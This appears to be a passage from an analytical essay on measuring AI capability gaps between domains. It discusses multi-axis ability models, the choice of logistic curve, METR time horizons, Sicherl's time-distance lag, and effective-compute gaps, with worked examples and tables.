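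The reversal happened because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which have high estimated difficulty because models struggled with them. Skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests such as GPQA Diamond, where they scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The lab then filled in some missing results by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above average people, who still ranked higher than they should have. Missing data therefore explains some of the problem, but a single axis also cannot represent a person who is better than a model at puzzles and worse at chemistry.

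### Four axes instead of one

In 2026 the lab replaced the single axis with four. Each test-taker $m$ has four abilities $\theta_{m,1}, \dots, \theta_{m,4}$, and each benchmark has four positive weights $a_{b,k}$, called loadings, which say how much each ability counts. With $d_b$ for the benchmark's difficulty and $g_b$ for the score that guessing would give, the expected score has the form

$$p_{m,b} = g_b + (1 - g_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{b,k}\,\theta_{m,k} - d_b\Big)$$

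Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most heavily.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Where the best models stand in six of the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI and a visual physics test | above average humans, below experts |
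| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | chemistry, biology and physics questions, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests | below the human groups, but untested |

Nobody has run the tests that define Legacy QA on current frontier models, so the models' position on that axis comes from the lab's assumptions. Any spread computed over all four axes would depend partly on those assumptions.

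The fit includes nine human tiers, from average humans to committees of domain experts, including two high-school tiers. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes when the lab made no further assumptions. The lab then required that a domain expert be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The runs still gave two solutions until the lab added a weaker assumption, that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. With three axes, the runs disagreed even under both assumptions.

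The lab compared versions by how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. On this measure, the four-axis model with the ordering assumptions beat the single-axis model by about 1,000 (± 33) and the four-axis model without those assumptions by about 107 (± 18). The larger gain is strong evidence that one axis is not enough to describe people and models together. It is weaker evidence about models alone, because the comparison included the human-easy benchmarks that had already put average people above experts.

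The same evidence doesn't precisely determine where the human tiers sit relative to the models. Four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but place the human tiers differently. On average, they put the tiers 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence and 1.58 higher on Legacy QA, with almost no change on the science axis. The frontier models stay in the same place. For comparison, the lab considers a model's ability well estimated when its standard deviation is below 0.33 units.

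Relative to people, the frontier's lead in agentic work over fluid intelligence is therefore about 3.4 units larger in the four runs than in the six. In the four, the best models are close to passing every tier on Agentic Capabilities and still below average humans on Fluid Intelligence. (The lab also extrapolates when each axis will pass each tier, and those dates move by months or years between the two groups of runs.)

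The ordering assumptions also do not give the axes a common unit. They require experts to be at least as good as generalists but do not set the size of the gap, and each axis can still be stretched if its loadings shrink to match. The four-axis model best supports an ordinal profile, such as "above every tier in science, below the experts in puzzles", which does not depend on the units. Judged this way, the frontier was very uneven in the summer of 2026.

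### How much the logistic curve decides

All these scales treat equal steps in log-odds as equal steps in ability, an assumption that Lewis criticises in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Models that score 27% and 88% are 3 units apart, with 50% a third of the way between them, only because of the logistic function. The ECI also assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve apart from a shift and a stretch. On any given benchmark, going from 27% to 50% must therefore reflect the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%.

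Without that assumption, the identification problem becomes much worse. Let $f_b$ be any rising curve that turns capability into a score on benchmark $b$, and let $h$ be any increasing function. Replacing each capability $C_m$ by $h(C_m)$, and each curve $f_b(x)$ by $f_b(h^{-1}(x))$, predicts the same scores:

$$f_b\big(h^{-1}(h(C_m))\big) = f_b(C_m)$$

Requiring the curves to be logistic rules out every $h$ except shifts and stretches. If the curves only have to rise, as in non-parametric Mokken scaling, the data can rank the models but can't determine the distances between them. The reversal theorem for ordinal scores then applies again, even within a single fit.

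The opposite approach is the Rasch model, which requires all benchmarks to have the same slope. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. Lewis accepts that this would be an interval scale, but his objection to treating log-odds as a measure of skill still applies. The ECI lies between the two approaches, because one unit multiplies the odds by a fixed factor within each benchmark, but that factor differs between benchmarks.

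Ho and colleagues tested one alternative curve, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the index does not need the logistic shape to predict scores. But this also supports Lewis, because two curves that imply different distances fit the data almost equally well. How much the distances differ depends on the part of the scale.

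| Curve | Step from 27% to 50%, as a multiple of the step from 50% to 88% | Step from 95% to 99.9%, as a multiple of the step from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Bell curve (probit) | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Straight line | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The three curves nearly agree in the middle of the range but differ by a factor of twelve near the top. This affects the general index less, partly because harder benchmarks replace easier ones as scores approach the maximum, and partly because most models have some scores in the middle range. Lewis concedes that another curve would mainly change the smaller intervals.

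Epoch argues that the ECI can be read as linear because a 10-point gain should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. This holds for odds by construction, since the model assumes that a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at any starting score. Epoch does not claim that everything else is linear in the index. When it launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, which is an exponential relationship.

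There is also some evidence that the scale is not arbitrary. Ho and colleagues' model had no information about release dates, yet the frontier's fitted capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. When they repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, 95% of the estimates of this rate lay between 0.43 and 0.64, and changing the benchmark that anchors the scale made little difference. A straight line is simple and useful for forecasting, but it shows a constant unit only if true progress was also constant, and nobody independently knows whether it was.

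Those checks also would not reveal a gradual change in the mix of domains, because dropping benchmarks at random keeps the mix about the same on average. Epoch found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Lewis suggests that part of this may come from the benchmarks, since those released from 2024 onwards concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong, and separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If Lewis is right, the general scale has shifted towards the domains where AI is ahead, and a domain index measured against it will understate those domains' lead.

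The choice of curve matters most for the domain indexes, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks to compute one. If a frontier model scores 99% on one benchmark and 95% on the other, the index has no harder test to show how far ahead the model is, so the estimate depends largely on the shape of the curve near 100%.

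## Task length as a common unit

Ability scales for separate domains have arbitrary zeros and units, so subtracting a score on one from a score on another is meaningless. A *time horizon* seems to avoid this problem by expressing ability in minutes of human work. An hour is the same length in mathematics and coding, so horizons in the two domains can be compared without deciding how many points on one benchmark equal a point on the other. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published the measure in 2025.

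### From success rates to minutes

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them and estimated the rest. A task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

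$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, not a number inferred from AI results.

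The equation implies that the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. With a slope of $\beta = 1$, it would succeed on 80% of 27.5-minute tasks, 50% of 110-minute tasks and 20% of 440-minute tasks.

The same curve gives a horizon at any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) states the formula:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

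The choice of success rate can create or remove a gap between domains. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in two domains, with a slope of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Its 80% horizons are then 15 minutes and 3.75 minutes, a fourfold gap that is absent at 50%. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

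METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, since it is usually several times faster than a person. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work.

### Why METR measures in time

Kwa and colleagues argue that the tasks in ordinary benchmarks are often artificial, and that benchmark makers often pick tasks that current models fail, which biases any comparison with people. They also argue that models reach the top of each benchmark so quickly that no single benchmark can compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Task length covers that whole range in a unit that people already understand.

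Task length predicts how well models do on software tasks. A linear fit of their average success rate to the logarithm of human completion time has an $R^2$ of about 0.8. But the measure was meant to compare models over six years, and the 2025 paper already warned that horizons can differ by a large factor between domains and between groups of people.

### Horizons outside software

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, tried the method on other domains in a preliminary note, *Cross-domain time horizon*. He used benchmarks with some human data: science questions (GPQA), contest mathematics (AIME), questions about videos (Video-MME), Tesla's self-driving software and the computer tasks of OSWorld. Few benchmarks publish a human time for every question, so the estimates are rougher than METR's own. For some benchmarks he divided the average human time by the human success rate, to allow for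 questions that people often fail. Four of the five domains had horizons roughly similar to software's, while the horizon on OSWorld was about 100 times shorter.

Published scores allow a rough check. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people solve about 73% of OSWorld tasks in a median time of about 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time solved a little over 40%. If every task had the median length and the slope were 1, a 40% success rate would mean a horizon of 75 seconds, and o3's software horizon would be 88 times as long. Dividing the human time by the human success rate raises the computer-use horizon to 102 seconds and lowers the ratio to 65. So there was a gap of roughly this size in 2025, but a reasonable change of method shifts the estimate by about a quarter.

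The full study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* by Kwa and Vincent Cheng, followed in July 2025 and covered nine benchmarks. Doubling times ranged from about 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about 4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result as similar exponential trends with different absolute horizons. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude".

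The table lists these results alongside later estimates for cybersecurity. The figures for mathematics and driving are converted from the note's growth rates, which were about 50-fold in a year for mathematics and sixfold in three years for driving.

| Domain | Success rate | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR, original tasks) | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 |
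| Software and research (METR, updated tasks) | 50% | from 2024 | 2.9 |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 50% | late 2023 to 2024 | 2.3 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 50% | one year to 2025 | 2.1 |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | 50% | three years to 2025 | 14 |
| Cybersecurity (UK AI Security Institute) | 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 |
| Offensive cybersecurity (Lyptus Research) | 50% | from 2024 | 5.7 |

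The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are well above both trends. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), which understates what the models can do but keeps the results comparable.

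The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours on offensive cyber tasks from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Its horizon on METR's software tasks was about 12 hours. The fourfold difference may partly reflect Lyptus's cap of two million tokens and the different experts who set the human times.

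### Minutes or doublings

Horizons share a unit, so researchers cannot rescale each domain separately, as they can with benchmark scores. They must still choose whether to measure the gap between domains in minutes or as a ratio. If software has a horizon of 100 minutes and computer use a horizon of 1 minute, the gap is 99 minutes or a factor of 100.

| After one year | Software | Computer use | Gap in minutes | Ratio |
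|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Both double every 4 months | 800 | 8 | 792 | 100 |
| Software every 2.5 months, computer use every 17 | 2,786 | 1.6 | 2,784 | about 1,700 |
| Software every 17 months, computer use every 2.5 | 163 | 28 | 135 | 5.9 |

If two domains have equal doubling times, the gap between them in minutes grows without limit while the ratio stays the same. At the two extremes of METR's range of doubling times, one domain gains about 4.1 more doublings a year than the other, which multiplies or divides the ratio by 17 each year. In the last row, computer use has made up most of the doublings by which it trailed software, yet the gap in minutes is wider than at the start. That gap would close only after about 19 months, when computer use overtakes software.

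Measuring the gap between domains in minutes is useful to an employer who wants to know how much paid work an AI can take over in each. A ratio is better for working out how many doublings the weaker domain needs to catch up, which can be converted into years of delay using that domain's growth rate. Whether domains are converging is a separate question, which depends on whether those with short horizons also tend to have short doubling times.

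Modest differences in doubling time are weak evidence that domains are diverging. When METR revised its task list in early 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two domains with those doubling times would diverge by more than half a doubling a year. Projections are even less certain. Moss found that four shapes of growth curve fit METR's data equally well but give different forecasts.

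### Where longer tasks are not harder

A horizon is meaningful only if success falls as tasks get longer, but on Video-MME, models do about as well on long videos as on short ones. A reader of Kwa's note objected that the length of a video is a poor guide to human effort, since a practised person might answer a question about an hour-long video in 5 to 10 minutes. The full study found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video tasks, and METR concluded that the horizon was not a sound measure for them.

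The horizon estimate is unreliable when task length has little effect on success. Suppose a system solves 60% of the tasks in a benchmark where every task takes people about 10 minutes. Its horizon is 15 minutes if the slope is 1, but 577 minutes if the slope is as low as 0.1. In such cases, most of the gap between two domains' horizons would come from their slopes.

Computer use is an intermediate case. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer workflows, reports that 76.3% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents, as are 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the easy ones. Length matters, but perception and interaction make many short tasks difficult, so the paper concludes that trends from software "transfer only partially". The hundredfold gap on OSWorld may therefore reflect poor vision and mouse control more than an inability to sustain long work,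 as another reader of Kwa's note suggested.

### Whose minutes

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR staff to fix issues in METR's code. If software horizons were based on contractors' times and cybersecurity horizons on the times of people who knew the target systems, much of the gap between the domains could come from the difference between the two groups of people.

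If one group of people takes ten times as long on every task, its domain's horizon is ten times longer at every date. This makes the ratio between the domains wrong but doesn't change its trend. An error that varies with task length also distorts the trend. Kwa and colleagues suspect this kind of error in SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. If those estimates are too low mainly for the easier tasks, the horizon appears to grow faster than it does. That would help explain why its doubling time is about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

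### What one doubling is worth

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* challenges the exponential trend in task horizons. Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks a model solves, and each extra 6% of the score adds about one doubling. A steady rise in the score therefore appears as exponential growth in the horizon. He attributes this to human completion times, which grow exponentially as tasks get harder for people. Studies of human response times support this, since the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve and a less able person takes a constant multiple of a more able person's time.

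Lewis also shows what follows from treating minutes as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, so the gain between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the gain would still be 40% as large as all earlier progress. Few people would accept either claim, which is a reason to compare abilities by ratios rather than differences. Lewis concedes, though, that the close fit between success and the logarithm of time is an empirical finding, and that employers pay for time. One could reasonably hold that the exponential growth is real and that intuitions about ability are logarithmic.

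Equal ratios of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve linking human time to AI difficulty. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though the advantage was uncertain for most individual systems. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

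If computer use made the first of those gains and software made the second, the ratio between their horizons would stay at 10, but software would have advanced further in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also comes only from software tasks. In other domains the flat stretch may lie elsewhere or not exist, so tasks at equal horizons may not be equally hard for AI. Task length therefore measures the human work an AI can replace, and using it to compare abilities brings back the exchange-rate problem.

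Their other result supports Lewis. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into time, then rescaled the estimates to match METR's chart. The two series nearly coincided ($R^2 = 0.996$). METR's published figures may therefore be closer to an ability index labelled in minutes than to true horizons, particularly for systems with published horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

### The ceiling on long tasks

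METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them when it released the suite. AISI's longest cybersecurity task takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six AISI tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

This ceiling distorts the spread, just as clipping distorts it with z-scores. Suppose the true software horizon goes from 16 hours to 64 while the computer-use horizon goes from 15 minutes to 30. The ratio between them doubles, from 64 to 128. But if the measured software horizon stays at 16 hours, the measured ratio halves, to 32.

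## Years and compute behind the leading domain

The 16-hour ceiling hides how far the software horizon has risen, but it doesn't hide when software passed the much shorter horizon that computer use has today. That date is all one needs to express the gap in calendar time. The *lag* of a domain is how long ago the leading domain stood where the lagging domain stands now. With $L(s)$ for the leader's frontier standing at date $s$, and $G(t)$ for the laggard's standing at the present date $t$, the lag is

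$$S(t) = t - \min\{s : L(s) \ge G(t)\}$$

If computer use reaches a 30-minute horizon in January 2027 and software first reached one in January 2025, the lag is two years, whether the software horizon has since grown to 16 or 64 hours.

Economists have used this quantity, called time distance, for decades to compare countries and social groups. Pavle Sicherl of the University of Ljubljana set it out in *Time-distance approach to the analysis of dynamic aspects of inequalities* (Sicherl, 1977) and developed the formulas in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987). *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (Sicherl, 2011) describes time distance as the horizontal distance between two rising curves at one level, whereas the usual gap is the vertical distance at one date.

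### Why rescaling leaves the lag alone

Applying any increasing function $f$ to both domains leaves the lag unchanged, because $f(L(s)) \ge f(G(t))$ holds exactly when $L(s) \ge G(t)$ does. Both conditions therefore first hold on the same date.

The lag requires one scale for both domains, and human percentiles provide it. Stretching either benchmark separately leaves the percentiles unchanged, and stretching the percentiles afterwards is an example of the transformation $f$. The reversal theorem relied on changing the distances between levels, which the lag doesn't use.

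In the invented example from the discussion of percentiles, domain A rose from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th while domain B rose from the 50th to the 80th, so the gap narrowed in percentile points but widened in z-scores. Suppose these rises took place between January 2024 and January 2026, and that A could have followed either of two histories.

| History of A | A passed the 50th percentile | A passed the 80th percentile | B's lag, January 2024 | B's lag, January 2026 | Spread |
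|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rise | January 2023 | July 2023 | 12 months | 30 months | wider |
| Slow rise | January 2019 | July 2023 | 60 months | 30 months | narrower |

The direction now depends on A's past. People who disagree about what a percentile point is worth will still agree on the lag if they agree on the dates.

When both curves are smooth, the lag changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 1 - \frac{v_G}{v_L}$$

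where $v_G$ is the laggard's present speed and $v_L$ is the leader's speed when it passed the same level. The lag shrinks if the laggard is going through that level faster than the leader did. Rescaling multiplies both speeds by the same factor, because both belong to the same level, and the factor cancels.

### What the measure costs

Measuring a lag in years still requires matching levels of capability across domains. Using percentiles means assuming that beating 80% of people at algebra is the same level as beating 80% at reading clocks, and using time horizons means assuming that an hour-long task represents the same level in every domain. An error in the matching changes the lag by the size of the error divided by the leading domain's rate of progress. If the estimated human times for computer tasks are half their true values, and the software horizon was doubling every four months when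 it passed that level, the estimated lag is four months too long.

Measuring the lag in years also requires a record of when the leading domain was at the lagging domain's current level. Sicherl's wage data for Finland began in 1958, and for several years of women's wages he had no published year in which men had earned the same, so he extrapolated backwards. New AI benchmarks often have this problem. If the leader's benchmark appeared in 2023, with frontier models already at the 70th percentile, and the laggard is at the 60th today, the data give only a minimum for the lag. Running the benchmark on older models can sometimes supply the missing scores.

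Even a full record has gaps, because the frontier jumps when companies release models. Suppose the leader went from the 40th percentile to the 90th between two releases a year apart, and the laggard is at the 60th. Under the lag's definition, the leader passed the laggard's level on the date of the second release. An analyst who draws a straight line between the releases gets a date 4.8 months after the first one in percentiles and 4.0 months after it in z-scores. Sicherl claims scale invariance only for lags estimated directly from the data, and interpolated lags do depend on the scale. The choice of scale can't change the lag by more than the interval between the releases.

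A lag measured in years can grow because the leading domain improved quickly years ago. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubled every 2 months from 1 minute to 16 minutes, and every 12 months after that. The lagging domain reaches 1 minute two years after the leader did, and then doubles every 4 months. Its lag grows from 24 months at 1 minute to 32 months at 16 minutes, even though its horizon is doubling faster than the leader's throughout that period.

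| | Laggard at 1 minute | Laggard at 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's present horizon | 40 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Ratio of the two horizons | 40 | 6.3 |
| Lag | 24 months | 32 months |

The lagging domain is now growing three times as fast as the leading one and will catch up 16 months after the second date. The lag has still grown by 8 months, because the leading domain covered the same stretch twice as fast as the lagging one did. Someone who looked only at the lag would report divergence shortly before the two domains met.

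Sicherl found a milder case in the hourly wages of men and women in Finnish manufacturing.

| | 1969 | 1976 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's wage as a multiple of women's | 1.43 | 1.37 | 1.31 |
| Difference, in 1970 prices | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Years since men earned what women earn now | 11 | 7 | 11 |

The ratio fell throughout, while the lag fell and then rose again because wages had nearly stopped growing by the late 1970s. Women needed five years for a rise that men had made in less than one around 1970. Sicherl concludes that neither kind of measure describes a disparity on its own, and reports both.

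### A hundredfold gap in months

When the leader has grown exponentially, the lag is the logarithm of the ratio between the domains divided by the leader's growth rate. For time horizons with a ratio $R$ and a doubling time $d_L$ for the leader, that means

$$S = d_L \log_2 R$$

METR's first author found a hundredfold gap between software and computer use, which is 6.6 doublings. That is a lag of about 27 months if software doubled every 4 months, or about 47 months if it doubled every 7, which is close to the rate METR measured for 2019 to early 2025. If software doubled every 4 months in the latest year and every 7 before that, the lag would be 37 or 38 months, with 3 doublings in the latest year and the remaining 3.6 in the 25 months or so before it.

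Because the lag is counted in doublings, errors in the ratio change it fairly little, and the growth rate affects it far more. The rough check on OSWorld gave a ratio of 88 or 65, depending on how one treats tasks that people fail. At METR's measured 6.8 months per doubling, these ratios correspond to lags of 44 and 41 months.

Sicherl distinguishes this backward-looking lag, which he calls *ex-post*, from the *ex-ante* time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. The *ex-ante* time depends on the laggard's own growth rate. Drawing level takes longer, since the leader keeps improving, and happens only if the laggard is growing faster. A headline's "years behind" could refer to any of these three times. For example, suppose the time horizon for computer use doubles every 4 months and the horizon for software doubles every 7, and software's is a hundred times longer. Computer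 use is then 47 months behind, needs 27 months to reach software's present horizon, and needs 62 months to draw level.

### Crossing dates on four axes

Human test-takers give another way to match levels. In the four-axis ability model, every axis is marked with the same human tiers. Stretching an axis moves the tiers and the models together, so it doesn't change the date when the frontier passed a tier. The lag between two axes at a given tier is the difference between those dates.

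Science leads by a wide margin. Every model on the science axis since 2023 is above all the human baselines, so the frontier passed every tier in 2023 at the latest (estimated probability 0.85 to 0.95). In six of the ten runs, the frontier at the end of August 2026 is level with skilled generalists in agentic work and at about the same tier in abstract puzzles. Both domains therefore trail science at that tier by at least two years and eight months. The exact lag is unknown because there are no records of the science frontier below the tiers.

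These runs also project that the puzzle frontier will pass domain experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028, putting it more than three years behind science at the first tier and at least four and a half years behind at the second. For agentic work, they project that the frontier will pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027.

The other four runs, which place the human tiers differently, change these lags.

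| Lag | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic work behind science, at the skilled-generalist tier | at least 2 years 8 months | shorter, because the crossing came earlier |
| Puzzles behind science, at the same tier | at least 2 years 8 months | longer, because the crossing is still ahead |
| Puzzles behind agentic work, at the same tier | about zero | still growing |

Science leads in both groups of runs, although the crossing dates differ between them by months or years. Puzzles trail agentic work in only one group, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

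The projected dates are also less reliable than the past ones for a reason unrelated to the runs. They extend the frontier's rate over the last year and a half in a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Changing the scale can therefore move the projected dates, but not the dates of past crossings. The model's 95% intervals are also wide, reaching as late as 2035 in the six runs.

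The science domain's lead also depends on what its tests measure. On WMDP Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, the domain-expert baseline is 43% and the best model scores 81%. Such tests measure recall across a whole field, which no specialist knows in full. A science axis based on doing research would probably show models passing the expert baseline later and science having a shorter lead.

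### The FLOP gap

Another measure of distance is how much more *effective compute* the harder domain needs. Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms need only a tenth of the operations to produce the same ability, each operation counts as ten. People usually give these distances in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten.

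*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) applies this unit to the whole economy. It defines the *effective FLOP gap* as the ratio of the effective compute needed to train an AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks to that needed for one that could perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The idea draws on Hans Moravec's image of a tide rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and science on the peaks. The gap corresponds to how much further the water must rise to cover the peaks once it has covered a fifth of the land.

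| Evidence | Implied gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Two more steps as large as the 300-fold one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 5 |
| Some language benchmarks need much less compute than others | more than 4 |
| Brain size and ability in people and animals | about 2 |
| Training on month-long tasks instead of 10-second ones | more than 5 |
| Davidson's best guess | 4, plausibly 1 to 8 |

The second row is the most relevant to the spread. Trends across the GPT models suggested that they would solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Davidson expected real work to vary more than the benchmarks do.

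Davidson estimated that the same four orders of magnitude of effective compute would take 8 years in a simple model where AI does none of the research, 5 years in his full model at its best-guess settings, and 3 years as the median over many settings. His model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later figures imply about 12-fold, which at a constant rate would cut the time from 10 years to 3.7. Updating the model with the newer figures, and with an estimate of how much AI research current systems can already do, moves its date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030.

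The gap is also limited as a measure of spread because it alone sets the spacing of all the tasks in the model's code. The code takes the seventh root of the gap and places 50% automation four factors of that size below full automation, 20% automation seven factors below, and 5% automation nine and a half. Raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks a thousandfold, while leaving the requirement for 20% automation alone, therefore also lowers the requirement for 5% automation about tenfold. A single gap can't describe a set of tasks in which a few are far harder than the rest and the others differ little.

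*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also links effective compute to the tasks AI can automate, and it lets users choose how much effective compute full automation requires. More recent forecasts of automated coding set that requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons. All of these models fix each task's compute requirement in advance, so the compute distance between two tasks can't change over time. The models therefore assume an answer to whether domains converge.

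### Score against compute

For single benchmarks, the distance can come from data. Within a family of models that a company trained in the same way at different sizes, the log-odds of the score tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_{10} C + \alpha$$

The score reaches 50% at $\log_{10} C = -\alpha/\beta$, and the difference between two benchmarks' values is their distance in orders of magnitude of compute. Suppose a model scores 88% on benchmark X and 27% on Y, with slopes of 1 and 0.5 logits per order of magnitude. X passed 50% two orders of magnitude ago, and Y will pass it after two more, so they are four apart. At the 88% level they are six apart, because Y climbs more slowly, so the distance again depends on the level chosen for the comparison.

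Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, extracted a few underlying capability measures from the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families, all before any fine-tuning into chatbots. The main measure rose linearly with log compute within each family they could check ($R^2$ above 0.9), including families trained mostly on code or on many languages. The families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

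Ho and colleagues used the same relationship to convert capability scores into training compute. On their scale, multiplying training compute by $e$ adds about 0.168 units. GPT-5 scores 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which corresponds to about 150 times as much training compute, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The slope comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The steepest of the three slopes gives a gap of 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the flattest gives 3.0.

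### Converting years into compute

If physical compute grows by a factor $g_c$ a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor $g_a$, a lag of $S$ years corresponds to

$$\Delta = S \log_{10}(g_c\, g_a)$$

orders of magnitude of effective compute. The table takes a fivefold yearly growth in physical compute and two estimates of efficiency gains, the threefold figure long in common use and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold.

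| Lag | Efficiency tripling each year | Efficiency rising sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 27 months (a 100-fold horizon gap, doubling every 4 months) | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 47 months (the same gap, doubling every 7 months) | 4.6 | 5.7 |

Ho and colleagues' estimates for the individual LLaMA families range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. Across that range, a two-year lag corresponds to between 1.4 and 4.8 orders of magnitude.

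Converting the lag to compute also gives up its main advantage. Effective compute increases with the date, so the conversion rescales the time axis, and rescaling this axis can reverse a trend too. If a lag falls from 24 months to 18 while the yearly growth of effective compute rises from 2.5-fold to 12-fold, the lag shrinks in years but grows in compute, from 0.8 orders of magnitude to 1.6. Years are better for describing what happened, and compute is better for forecasts in which its growth is expected to change, but only if compute drives progress in the lagging domain.

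### Does compute drive every domain?

The work of Ruan and colleagues is the best evidence that capability follows compute. When the training recipe stays the same, more compute raises capability predictably, even in specialised model families. Time horizons in METR's domains double at very different rates, but this is consistent with capability following compute, since each domain could have its own slope. At 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a tenfold increase corresponded to about four doublings in the fastest domain and 0.6 in the slowest.

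But since late 2024, companies have put much more effort into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring rule rewards success. The companies choose the tasks, and mathematics and code are convenient because a program can check the answers. Every model that advanced Ho and colleagues' frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model trained this way. Ho and colleagues score o1-mini, a small reasoning model, at 2.16, slightly above GPT-4.5 at 2.09, although GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out. They also warn that better algorithms may change the slope, so that the efficiency gain depends on the scale of training.

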